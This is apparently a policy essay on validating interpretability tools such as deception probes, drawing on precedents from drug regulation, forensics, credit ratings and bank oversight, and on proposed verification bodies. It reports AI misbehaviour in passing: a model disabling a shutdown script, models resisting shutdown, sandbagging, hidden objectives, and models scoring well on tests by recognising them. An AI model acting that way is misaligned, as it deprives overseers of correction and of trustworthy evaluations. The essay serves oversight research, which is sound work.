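Even if developers fully complied with a rule about training on the tool, they could still retrain until a model passed. If flawed data makes every attempt bad, unlimited retraining is enough to make the tool useless. Limiting each project to two attempts would cut the share of projects that release a bad model from 50% to 9.5%, so a rule about what happens after the tool flags a model is also needed.

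## Whether validation happens without an institution demanding it

A rule that reserves a tool for testing, or limits retraining, works only if someone has measured how often the tool misses a bad model. Measuring this takes time and money, and a poor result can embarrass the company that relies on the tool, so people who put governance first can expect developers to skip it until an institution insists. People who put validation first can answer that researchers tested saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and deception probes without a regulator ordering them to.

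Drug regulation, forensic science, credit rating and banking have all faced this question, with different results.

### Drugs and forensic evidence

Until 1962, US law required drug companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Doctors relied largely on their own experience and on studies that often had no comparison group. Better methods were available by 1948, when British researchers published a randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, but companies did not have to use them. Congress changed the law after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The 1962 amendments required companies to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies.

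The Food and Drug Administration, with help from the National Academy of Sciences, then reviewed the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective. The legal demand for evidence of effectiveness prompted this review, which was possible because researchers had for years had a good way to test whether a drug worked.

American courts began accepting fingerprint evidence in 1911 and later accepted comparisons of bite marks, hairs and bullets. They relied mainly on examiners' experience and earlier rulings rather than measured error rates. In 2009, a committee of the National Research Council concluded that nuclear DNA analysis was the only forensic method rigorously shown to consistently link a sample to a particular person.

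In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology accepted fingerprint comparison as valid, largely because of two recent studies. But the false-match rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to the first study and 1 in 18 according to the second. The FBI had published the first study in 2011, a century after courts began accepting the method. The council found that bite-mark comparison fell far short of scientific standards.

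Both reviews were only advisory. The Department of Justice declined to adopt the council's recommendations about which evidence courts should admit, and many judges kept admitting methods the council had criticised.

The forensic case counts against a simple version of the governance-first view. Courts had the power to exclude untested methods, and defence lawyers had a reason to challenge them, yet for decades judges rarely demanded error rates. The case also supports the worry that institutions are slow to stop trusting a tool, though researchers have not yet studied whether this happens with interpretability tools.

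### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008, banks packaged home loans into securities, and investors relied on agencies such as Moody's to rate their safety. The bank selling a security chose the agency and paid for the rating. The policy analyst Keller Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's analyst thought a package did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire* quotes similar testimony from Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, who put much of the blame on this conflict of interest and on "rating shopping" by sellers.

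The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that rating. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) says that scholars and regulators generally agree that the rating agencies' failures were central to the crisis.

Scholl treats those failures mainly as a problem of incentives, and Bradshaw's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2021) blames the agencies' "reckless pursuit of profits". The agencies' methods were also poor. The commission found that Moody's had no model designed for the particular risks of subprime securities until late 2006, after it had rated nearly 19,000 of them. Its methods also made too little allowance for a large fall in house prices.

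An honest agency using those methods would still have rated many securities too highly. If the methods had been better but agencies had still been paid the same way, a strict agency would have lost business to a lenient one. Validation and incentives both failed, and each failure made the other worse. An agency that earned more by rating more securities had little reason to pay for a model that would lead it to reject them.

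The law did not correct either problem. The government officially recognised certain agencies, but a 2006 law barred their regulator from controlling the substance of their ratings or their methods. The agencies therefore had official status without having to show any outsider that their methods worked. Congress passed reforms in 2010, but Partnoy still saw problems seven years later.

### Model validation at banks

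Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate their losses. US regulators issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997 and on all models in 2011. Banks relied heavily on the 2011 guidance, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

Regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides validation into three parts. Reviewers assess whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep checking it as conditions change. They normally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need prevents this, the bank should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

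The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made. A deception probe needs reviewers with all three. The investigators in the sandbagging game had expertise and independence, but no measured error rate. An expert inside a company may know the error rate but lack the authority to delay a release.

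The new guidance is a weaker demand. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, the systems most like frontier models, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

It also mentions interpretability measures as a practical way to assess some models' designs, but does not explain how a bank should validate those measures. A bank could presumably choose partial dependence plots as its measure, even though Xin and colleagues showed how to manipulate them.

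The change could help show why banks validate their models, though the guidance is too recent to draw a conclusion. If banks cut back, that would suggest they had validated their models in large part because regulators demanded it, whereas continuing as thoroughly as before would suggest that they value the results or fear other penalties.

### Auditors that developers choose and pay

In AI, the closest parallel to a rating agency is an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government would license to check developers against public standards. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill from July, would require each of the largest developers to retain an IVO to assess how the developer manages catastrophic risks. The IVO would report to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could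 not hide a bad report from the government.

In an article also from July, Scholl criticises an earlier version in which developers volunteer for checks in return for some protection from lawsuits. He expects IVOs to apply the minimum standard and compete for clients on speed and price. He also doubts that customers would correct this. Someone buying a building wants it to meet strict fire codes because she could lose the building, but someone buying an AI service might prefer a lenient IVO because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

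In a hypothetical case, an IVO earns $10 million a year from a developer that would leave if the IVO were strict, and losing its licence would cost the IVO $100 million. If leniency carries a 2% chance each year of losing the licence, the expected cost is $2 million a year, so the IVO makes more money by being lenient. If the government repeated enough assessments to raise that chance to 20%, the expected cost would be $20 million a year, and the IVO would do better by being strict.

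But repeating an assessment exposes leniency only if the second assessment can show that the first was wrong. If nobody knows how often a deception probe misses deception, a careful IVO and a careless one could both report finding no deception, and the government could not tell them apart. Better incentives therefore depend partly on validated tools.

Supporters had addressed part of Scholl's objection before he made it. In June, Fathom, the nonprofit behind much of this proposal, published *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which calls for licensing, financial independence and conflict-of-interest rules. Fathom wants IVOs to test the models with their own tools, not just check whether developers do what they claim. It would make participation compulsory for catastrophic risks, and it concedes some of Scholl's point by accepting that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better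 than compulsory ones. The Foundation for American Innovation, by contrast, counts competition among specialists as a strength of the FRONTIER Act.

The bill includes several of these protections:

- The Department of Commerce would set rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their funding.
- An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified did not control catastrophic risk adequately, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.
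- The department could order another assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings.
- The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry.

To get a licence, an applicant would also have to submit its proposed methods, and the department would have to find them adequate. The department would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. An IVO that relied on a deception probe might then have to show that the probe worked on current models. The bill does not set a minimum detection rate, so the strictness of the test would depend on the officials who apply it.

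A developer would still choose its own IVO. The IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so the main penalty for a careless assessment would be losing its licence.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money. But an insurer also needs a way to estimate the risk. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risks. Freedman and Hadfield have both promoted versions of the IVO model, and Freedman runs Fathom.

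Assigning IVOs to developers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve safety testing. A regulator might be able to keep that competition by giving IVOs models with planted behaviours and assigning more work to those that found more of them. IVOs would then compete on accuracy, at least for the kinds of behaviour the regulator had planted.

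There is little practical experience to settle the dispute. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five IVOs, and Virginia has ordered a study. Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes a one-day role-play with the research group Transluce, which covered vulnerable code and material encouraging self-harm. Neither case required finding a hidden objective. Fathom itself describes the field of AI evaluation as young and not yet adequate in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*

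### What researchers do unprompted

Interpretability researchers do test each other's tools without being told to, but unevenly. Showing that a popular method fails can make a good paper. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that repeating an experiment or making a small correction usually brings little prestige. They say much of this work ends up scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers struggle to find it.

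The main example is two conflicting accounts of how small networks learn group operations. Both had passed peer review, but they could not be compared because their methods differed.

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues called for a shared platform where researchers could keep reviewing work after publication. Suppose someone posts a claim that a certain circuit produces refusals, along with the code. Another researcher repeats the experiment with a different measure of the output and finds that different components rank as most important. That result stays attached to the claim. If the same problem appears in other studies, someone proposes a guideline, such as reporting both measures, and others argue for or against it with their own experiments. Professional auditors could later adopt the guideline.

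The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would warn people following the claim. AI agents could help trace these connections, with humans checking their work. To make reviewing more rewarding, the platform would give researchers a public record of their reviews, replications and negative results, which they could show employers.

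Lan and colleagues cite precedents for shared guidelines, including a 2001 standard for reporting gene-activity experiments, but they have not tried the platform and do not yet have users. They warn against trusting any auditing system built this way until researchers have tested and refined it. Most of them are affiliated with one company, Martian. One of them, Barez, also led the survey that proposed the five measurements, so the two papers are not independent calls for standards.

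The platform would make voluntary checking easier to find and perhaps more common, but it would not give anyone access to a closed model, and a company could ignore it.

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues propose that one of the main machine-learning conferences, rather than a government, add a requirement. Authors would have to list every safety claim in a paper, the evidence someone would need to check it, the version of the model tested and the main uncertainties. Each claim would then go into one of three tiers.

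| Tier | Who can check the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, using published prompts, code and instructions | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, because publication would be dangerous | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not a conclusion that a model is safe to release |

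The restricted tier is the most useful part for absence claims. A company could keep its evidence secret, but could not then use it in a NeurIPS paper to argue that its model was below a danger threshold.

The plan has three stages. In the first year, authors would complete a checklist and ordinary reviewers would check it. In the second, a panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI institutes would examine confidential evidence for at most five papers. In the third, accepted papers would carry a label showing who could check their claims. Authors who broke the rules could face anything from a request for revisions to rejection.

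Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a conference rule is needed, citing the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave AI developers an average score of 40 out of 100. The score suggests that voluntary disclosure leaves much out, but not that a conference rule would fix this. Their best precedent is a reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019 and other conferences later adopted, which shows that such rules can spread. They do not report a trial of their own proposal.

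They expect developers to comply because peer review gives their claims more legitimacy. That incentive may work for companies that want to publish at NeurIPS, but a system card does not need a conference's approval, so the imagined company could put "no sign of deception" in its system card and never submit a paper.

Disclosure also differs from validation. Their paper includes an invented submission about dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, in which a language model helps judge the answers. The submission openly states that the judge's error rate has not been estimated. Readers would learn that the error rate was missing, which is an improvement, but someone would still have to decide whether to accept the claim without it.

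### Where the precedents do not fit

The precedents differ from a search for hidden objectives in whether anyone eventually learns the right answer and in how quickly the thing being tested changes.

| Method | How people can find its errors | How quickly its subject changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | Compare patients who received the drug with those who did not | The drug stays the same |
| Fingerprint comparison | Test examiners on prints from known people | Fingerprints barely change |
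| Credit rating | Wait to see who repays, sometimes for years | New kinds of security can appear within a few years |
| Bank model | Compare its predictions with later results | Customers and markets keep changing |
| Deception probe | Test it on planted behaviour, since a natural hidden objective may never show itself | A new model can arrive within months |

A drug trial works because researchers can see whether patients recover, but a model's hidden objective may never produce an outcome to count. A reader commenting on Scholl's article similarly argued that rating agencies could at least read all the loan data, whereas an auditor can understand only part of what happens inside a model.

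Forensic science offers the closest parallel for testing interpretability tools. Researchers can give an examiner two prints whose source they know, much as they can give an investigator a model whose objective they planted. In both fields, the test cases may not resemble real ones. Prints made in a laboratory, for example, may be clearer than those from a crime scene.

Banking is a closer comparison than the review of older drugs when it comes to speed, because banks keep checking their models as conditions change. The drug review took almost two decades, and if a study of a deception probe took even two years, the model it covered might no longer be in use. A rule for interpretability tools would therefore have to require quick tests on each new version as well as one thorough study.

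Drugs, forensic evidence and credit ratings are well-known precedents partly because something went wrong. Fields where practitioners tested their methods without outside pressure seldom produce scandals or reforms, so those precedents cannot show how often voluntary validation is enough. DNA analysis is a partial counterexample. Research scientists had already tested the basic techniques for their own purposes before forensic laboratories adopted them, although early court challenges also pushed those laboratories to improve.

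The drug law worked quickly in one sense, because it demanded a kind of trial that researchers already knew how to run. Regulators could make a similar demand now for some uses of a deception probe, by requiring a developer to measure the probe's false-alarm rate on each new model and its detection rate on planted deception. If they demanded proof that a model had no hidden objective, no developer could supply it with today's methods. Regulators would have to block every model or, as the courts did with bite marks, accept evidence that could not support the claim.

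## What each view means for alignment research priorities

Regulators can require only the tests that researchers know how to run, so current alignment research affects what regulators can require later. Funders and researchers have to choose among improving tools, improving institutions and testing both together. Some critics would move effort out of interpretability altogether.

### Validation first

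Someone who puts validation first would begin by building many more test models. The 56-model comparison covered only 14 behaviours. If a tool had found all 14, that result would support a detection rate of about 81% on similar behaviours, because a tool with that rate has a 5% chance of finding 14 out of 14. To support a rate of 95%, it would have to find 59 different behaviours without a miss, and to support 99%, 299. The collection would also need harmless decoys to measure false alarms.

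Next, a second team would try to replicate each important finding with its own code, new prompts and different settings, and would publish the result even if the replication failed. Researchers would then report every tool's error rates beside those of the simplest method that does the same job. They would measure these error rates again on each new model, and on copies trained to score well on the tool.

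### Governance first

Someone who puts governance first would spend the money on access, records and staff. A useful access right would let reviewers run their own code on the activations of the model on sale, choose which layer to read, and train a copy. The developer would have to keep a copy of every released model and report every probe run, including those it considered unreliable. Reviewers' salaries could come from a levy that developers pay but cannot direct. Rules written before any test would state what happens when a tool flags a problem and which tools the developer may not use in training.

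Some of this is technical research. For example, nobody has shown how to let outsiders patch a commercial model's components without revealing its architecture. Records also need protection against tampering. Each entry in a log could contain a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so a company could not delete an alarming run without leaving a trace. The company could still never log the run, so somebody would have to compare the log with the company's computing records.

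### Both at once

Advocates of developing both governance and technical validation would run shared pilots on real models. The six-part pilot described earlier covers claims about refusal, which ordinary tests can settle, so a pilot on hidden objectives would need a different design.

Suppose a developer supplies ten copies of a commercial model. An outside body plants a hidden objective in five and gives the other five harmless extra training. The evaluators know there are five of each but not which are which. Random guessing would sort all ten correctly only about once in 252 attempts, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the evaluators' methods worked on objectives of this kind.

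The same exercise would also test the institution. Organisers could record how long the evaluators waited for working access, what the developer tried to redact, and whether a flag reached anyone with authority to delay a release. Ten copies are too few to measure an error rate precisely, and the objectives would still be planted.

| Programme | What it would postpone | What should change its supporters' minds |
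|---|---|---|
| Validation first | Official certificates, and rules that accept an internal test as proof of safety | Tools have low measured error rates, but developers still ignore or withhold their results |
| Governance first | New methods, and attempts to reverse-engineer whole models | Several independent teams with full access cannot tell models with hidden objectives from harmless ones |
| Both at once | Binding rules, and tests on the largest models | Pilots reveal nothing that tests on open models had missed, or developers volunteer only claims they are sure to pass |

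The sandbagging game counts somewhat against the governance-first view, because the investigators misjudged most of the models despite having full access. But it involved only one team, and researchers would need more varied audits before abandoning the programme.

### An illustration with two factors

A simple model with invented numbers helps compare these programmes. Let *V* be the chance that a tool's conclusion is right, and *G* the chance that people use the tool properly and report its results honestly. If the two are independent, relying on the tool is sound with probability *V* × *G*.

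At *V* = 0.3 and *G* = 0.6, that probability is 0.18. Adding 0.1 to *V* raises it to 0.24, while adding 0.1 to *G* raises it to 0.21. As in the earlier *p* × *q* example, the same increase helps more when applied to the weaker factor, so *V* is the better priority here unless raising it by 0.1 takes more than twice the resources needed to raise *G* by 0.1.

Whether anyone should rely on the tool also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If relying on it wrongly does three times as much harm as relying on it rightly does good, the average result is *VG* − 3(1 − *VG*), which is positive only when *VG* exceeds 0.75. Both factors must therefore be above 0.75, however high the other is. *VG* is only 0.6 for a perfect tool when *G* is 0.6, and 0.3 for perfect institutions when *V* is 0.3. If the two factors are equal, each has to be above about 0.87.

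More generally, if a mistake costs *c* times the gain, *VG* has to exceed *c*/(1 + *c*).

| Use of the tool | Cost of a mistake, relative to the gain | *VG* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which responses to read | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Delaying a release for more tests | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accepting a developer's claim about a moderate risk | 3 | 0.75 |
| Releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe | 20 | 0.95 |

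At 0.18, only the first use is worthwhile. A rise to 0.24 would not change any of these decisions, so a funder who cares about the most serious uses can go wrong by favouring the weaker factor. She has to ask whether both factors can ever get high enough for those uses. If no foreseeable research could raise *V* above 0.7, better institutions would never justify relying on the tool to release a dangerous model, though they could still stop people from relying on it.

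The factors can also affect each other. If better access lets outsiders find and fix a probe's mistakes, raising *G* also raises *V*. In the example, adding 0.1 to *G* becomes the better choice if it also adds at least about 0.043 to *V* (0.7 × 0.343 = 0.24). A rule that keeps a tool out of training can similarly keep *V* from falling. Raising *V* can also raise *G*, since a manager may find it harder to dismiss an alarm from a tool with a known error rate.

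The two factors also may not be independent, because a developer may misreport mainly the results that are correct and unwelcome. If both factors are 0.87, the chance that reliance is sound could then be as low as 0.74, just below the level needed for a claim about a moderate risk.

### The argument for shifting effort to coordination

The model assumes that interpretability deserves a large share of the effort. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), who later co-founded the French AI safety centre CeSIA, disputed this in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued that for almost any practical goal, a method without interpretability would probably work better, and that too many junior researchers were choosing the field.

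Charbel-Raphaël thought that detecting deception from a model's internals was out of reach. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, had described eight levels of interpretability, and only the top two offered any way to deal with deception. Charbel-Raphaël put the field at the second level from the bottom.

He also quoted an argument from Hubinger that bears on absence claims. A model might seize power if it had the chance and yet have no plan to do so, just as a robot that cleans factories has no plan for what to do in a jungle. A perfect probe could search the model's activations during ordinary tests and correctly find no deceptive thoughts, but that result would be little evidence of what the model would do when an opportunity arose.

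Charbel-Raphaël preferred prevention, and wanted developers to build models that reason in written English, which people can monitor. He also wanted more work on audits, dangerous-capability tests and public understanding of the risks. He argued that there is "a level of coordination above which we don't die", whereas even a complete solution to interpretability would leave other dangers.

That comparison favours coordination partly by definition, because enough coordination would include an agreement not to build dangerous systems at all. It also differs from the governance-first view, because Charbel-Raphaël wanted institutions that would reduce risk whether or not interpretability tools ever worked, not mainly institutions that would make the tools' results trustworthy.

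Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that Galileo would have struggled to give a practical reason for studying astronomy. Ngo thought interpretability was the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and that safety by design depended on that understanding. But he agreed that people were probably giving the field too much weight, judging by the number of junior researchers in it.

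His reply is a good reason to keep funding curiosity-driven work, but it does not help a regulator who has to decide whether to accept a probe result this year. The reply is also hard to test, since a breakthrough could always be a few years further off.

Charbel-Raphaël had warned that interpretability could also make models more capable, and that optimising against a tool could teach a model to trick it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that these problems seem to affect any method of building aligned models. He suspected that the real aim was a very long pause in AI progress. Charbel-Raphaël's post did say that humanity should wait a couple of decades and then reconsider, so part of the dispute is about whether to build advanced AI soon, not about which research to fund.

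In a later review of his own post, Charbel-Raphaël was more hopeful about the tools. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he was surprised by how well the sleeper-agent probe generalised. He also withdrew most of his warning that publishing useful interpretability research would be dangerous. But he still put coordination first, and still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task.

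The probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues weakens that last point somewhat, because it detected lies that were not evident from the transcripts. But it is a trained detector and does not explain how the model produces a lie, so its success gives little support to the more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering a model.

### Judging tools by what they are good for

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had largely given up that hope as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging research by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a problem expected with future ones. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail. They limit open-ended exploration to a set period, ideally about two weeks, then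 look for a task that would show whether they have learned anything.

The team's main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of alignment tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had built the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of investment in them.

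This is a good case for working with a model's internals, because the output tests were no longer informative. It is weaker as a measurement of the model's true misbehaviour. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the direction might have contained something related to misalignment, and that the edit would then have caused some of the bad behaviour, but doubts this happened.

Its second example needed no tool for inspecting the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and hypothesized that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. A later test by another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so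 the explanation may not apply to every model.

This approach validates a tool by testing whether it helps with a task, rather than whether its explanation matches the model's computation. That is easier to test, and it would keep researchers from working for years to improve a number with no clear practical meaning. The team says it made this mistake in 2024 by measuring how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations. But a tool can do well on a task for the wrong reasons. The team warns that a lie detector that only recognises explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score very well and still miss strategic deception. A regulator would therefore need to know how closely the task matched the claim it was assessing.

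Others think the approach gives up too much. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply from the same month, argues that a full mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that a tool that describes a model's thinking in words can invent the thinking it is supposed to monitor. Activation oracles do carry this risk, though scoring them on cases with known answers would expose some of the invented descriptions.

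The ambitious goal is demanding. In a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's post, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a sufficiently complete explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. An auditor reading 100 pages a day would need more than five years to finish it. Greenblatt thought mechanistic interpretability probably had to succeed on this scale to be useful, but he thought the path was easier for methods, such as probes, that look directly for high-level properties.

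The comments on the pragmatic proposal also reopened the 2023 dispute. A commenter addressed as Richard, probably Ngo since he makes the same argument, wrote that mechanistic interpretability and the basic theory of intelligent agents were roughly the only parts of AI safety that seemed "robustly good" to him. With almost all governance work, he was unsure whether it helped, harmed or made no difference. Shah replied that most progress comes from incremental work, and that such work could substantially reduce the risk. In contrast to Richard's support for interpretability, a critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said he had left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, and that its disappointing results were entirely foreseeable.

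Nanda set out the same position in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after his team published. His 2026 defence of research on training with model internals is consistent with that position, because he wanted researchers to test experimentally whether such training damages the tools.

### Amodei's case for urgency

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems in models, including deception and power-seeking. He said he would bet strongly on achieving this within 5 to 10 years, but thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by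 2027.

He wanted other AI companies, academics and neuroscientists to put more effort into the field. For governments he proposed two policies:

- rules requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release;
- controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which he believed could give the United States a lead of one or two years, some of which it could spend on improving interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

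Amodei opposed legally requiring companies to run interpretability tests at that stage, because it wasn't clear what the law should specify. His position was close to validation-first, with institutions used mainly to share information and gain time. He also had a commercial interest in interpretability. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn it into a business advantage, especially in industries where customers value explanations.

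As 2027 approaches, published test results fall well short of Anthropic's goal. Even the best tool in the 56-model comparison often missed the planted behaviour, and it did not look inside the model. Anthropic may have better unpublished methods, but outsiders cannot credit it with those.

Amodei's views on regulation have changed more than his view of interpretability. In June 2026, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough because the dangers had become real. He called for compulsory outside tests of the most powerful models, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for governments to have the power to block a release if the risks were unacceptable. His list of proposals does not mention interpretability.

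By September, Amodei also wanted developers to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that risk prevention needed time to keep up with capabilities. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and he listed interpretability as one use of that time. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back.

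That leaves him closer to building both at once. His essays also point to governance that the two-factor model leaves out, namely rules that delay dangerous models until better tools exist, rather than rules that make a tool's results more trustworthy. A researcher who thinks today's tools are poor has little reason to support a certificate based on them but a strong reason to support a slowdown.

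### Whether validation can keep pace

How much a slowdown would help depends on how long validation takes compared with how long a model stays in use. Suppose validating a tool on a new model takes four months, and the developer replaces the model every six. The developer then has validation results for the current model during only two of every six months.

Developers could avoid some of this delay by running the tests before release. They could also keep a fixed set of planted behaviours and train them into each new version, so that researchers would not have to redesign the study. But reusing the set works only if its behaviours still resemble the ones people fear. A set built for chatbots might not include an agent that deceives only after several days of work.

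AI is also speeding up AI development. If progress continued at the rate METR estimated for Anthropic, gains that used to take two years would take about 13 months. A validation programme that kept working at its old speed would fall further behind with each generation of models.

### What automated research changes

Researchers can use the same AI systems to speed up validation. Amodei writes that in four years models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Google DeepMind reports that interpretability researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out. Agents could train hundreds of test models, try a probe on every layer and repeat another team's experiment overnight.

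In the two-factor model, this makes *V* easier to raise, which at first favours technical work. But if *V* gets close to 1 while *G* stays at 0.6, their product cannot exceed 0.6, and almost all further improvement has to come from institutions.

Time has a similar effect. Suppose the four months of validation consist of three months of experiments and one month of arranging access and reviewing results. If AI makes the experiments three times as fast, validation takes two months. But if AI also lets the developer replace its model every three months, the results still apply for only a third of the time. Even if the experiments were instant, the remaining month would mean the results applied for only two-thirds of the time. A standing access agreement could cut that month to a few days, but somebody has to negotiate it beforehand. Congress can take several years to pass a law, as Amodei notes,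 and legislators would still have to agree on it even if AI helped with the drafting.

This supports starting on institutions early, even for someone who thinks the tools are the weaker factor today. However, it assumes that automation makes good validation take much less work. Agents can produce more planted behaviours, but they cannot supply confirmed examples of a hidden objective that arose in ordinary training. If the main problem is a lack of those examples, a thousand more experiments may raise *V* very little.

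Automation also raises the question of who checks the AI researcher. If a developer uses one model to validate a deception probe on another with similar training, both models might share the tendency the probe is supposed to find. Barez and colleagues discuss the governance of automated interpretability separately, proposing guardrails and a continuing role for human analysis.

One safeguard would be to test the AI researcher in the same way as the tools. An outside body could plant behaviours in some models and see whether the AI researcher reported what it found. The outside body would have to keep the planted behaviours secret, because the developer could otherwise train its AI researcher to do well on the test. As experiments become cheaper, their value depends more on this secrecy.
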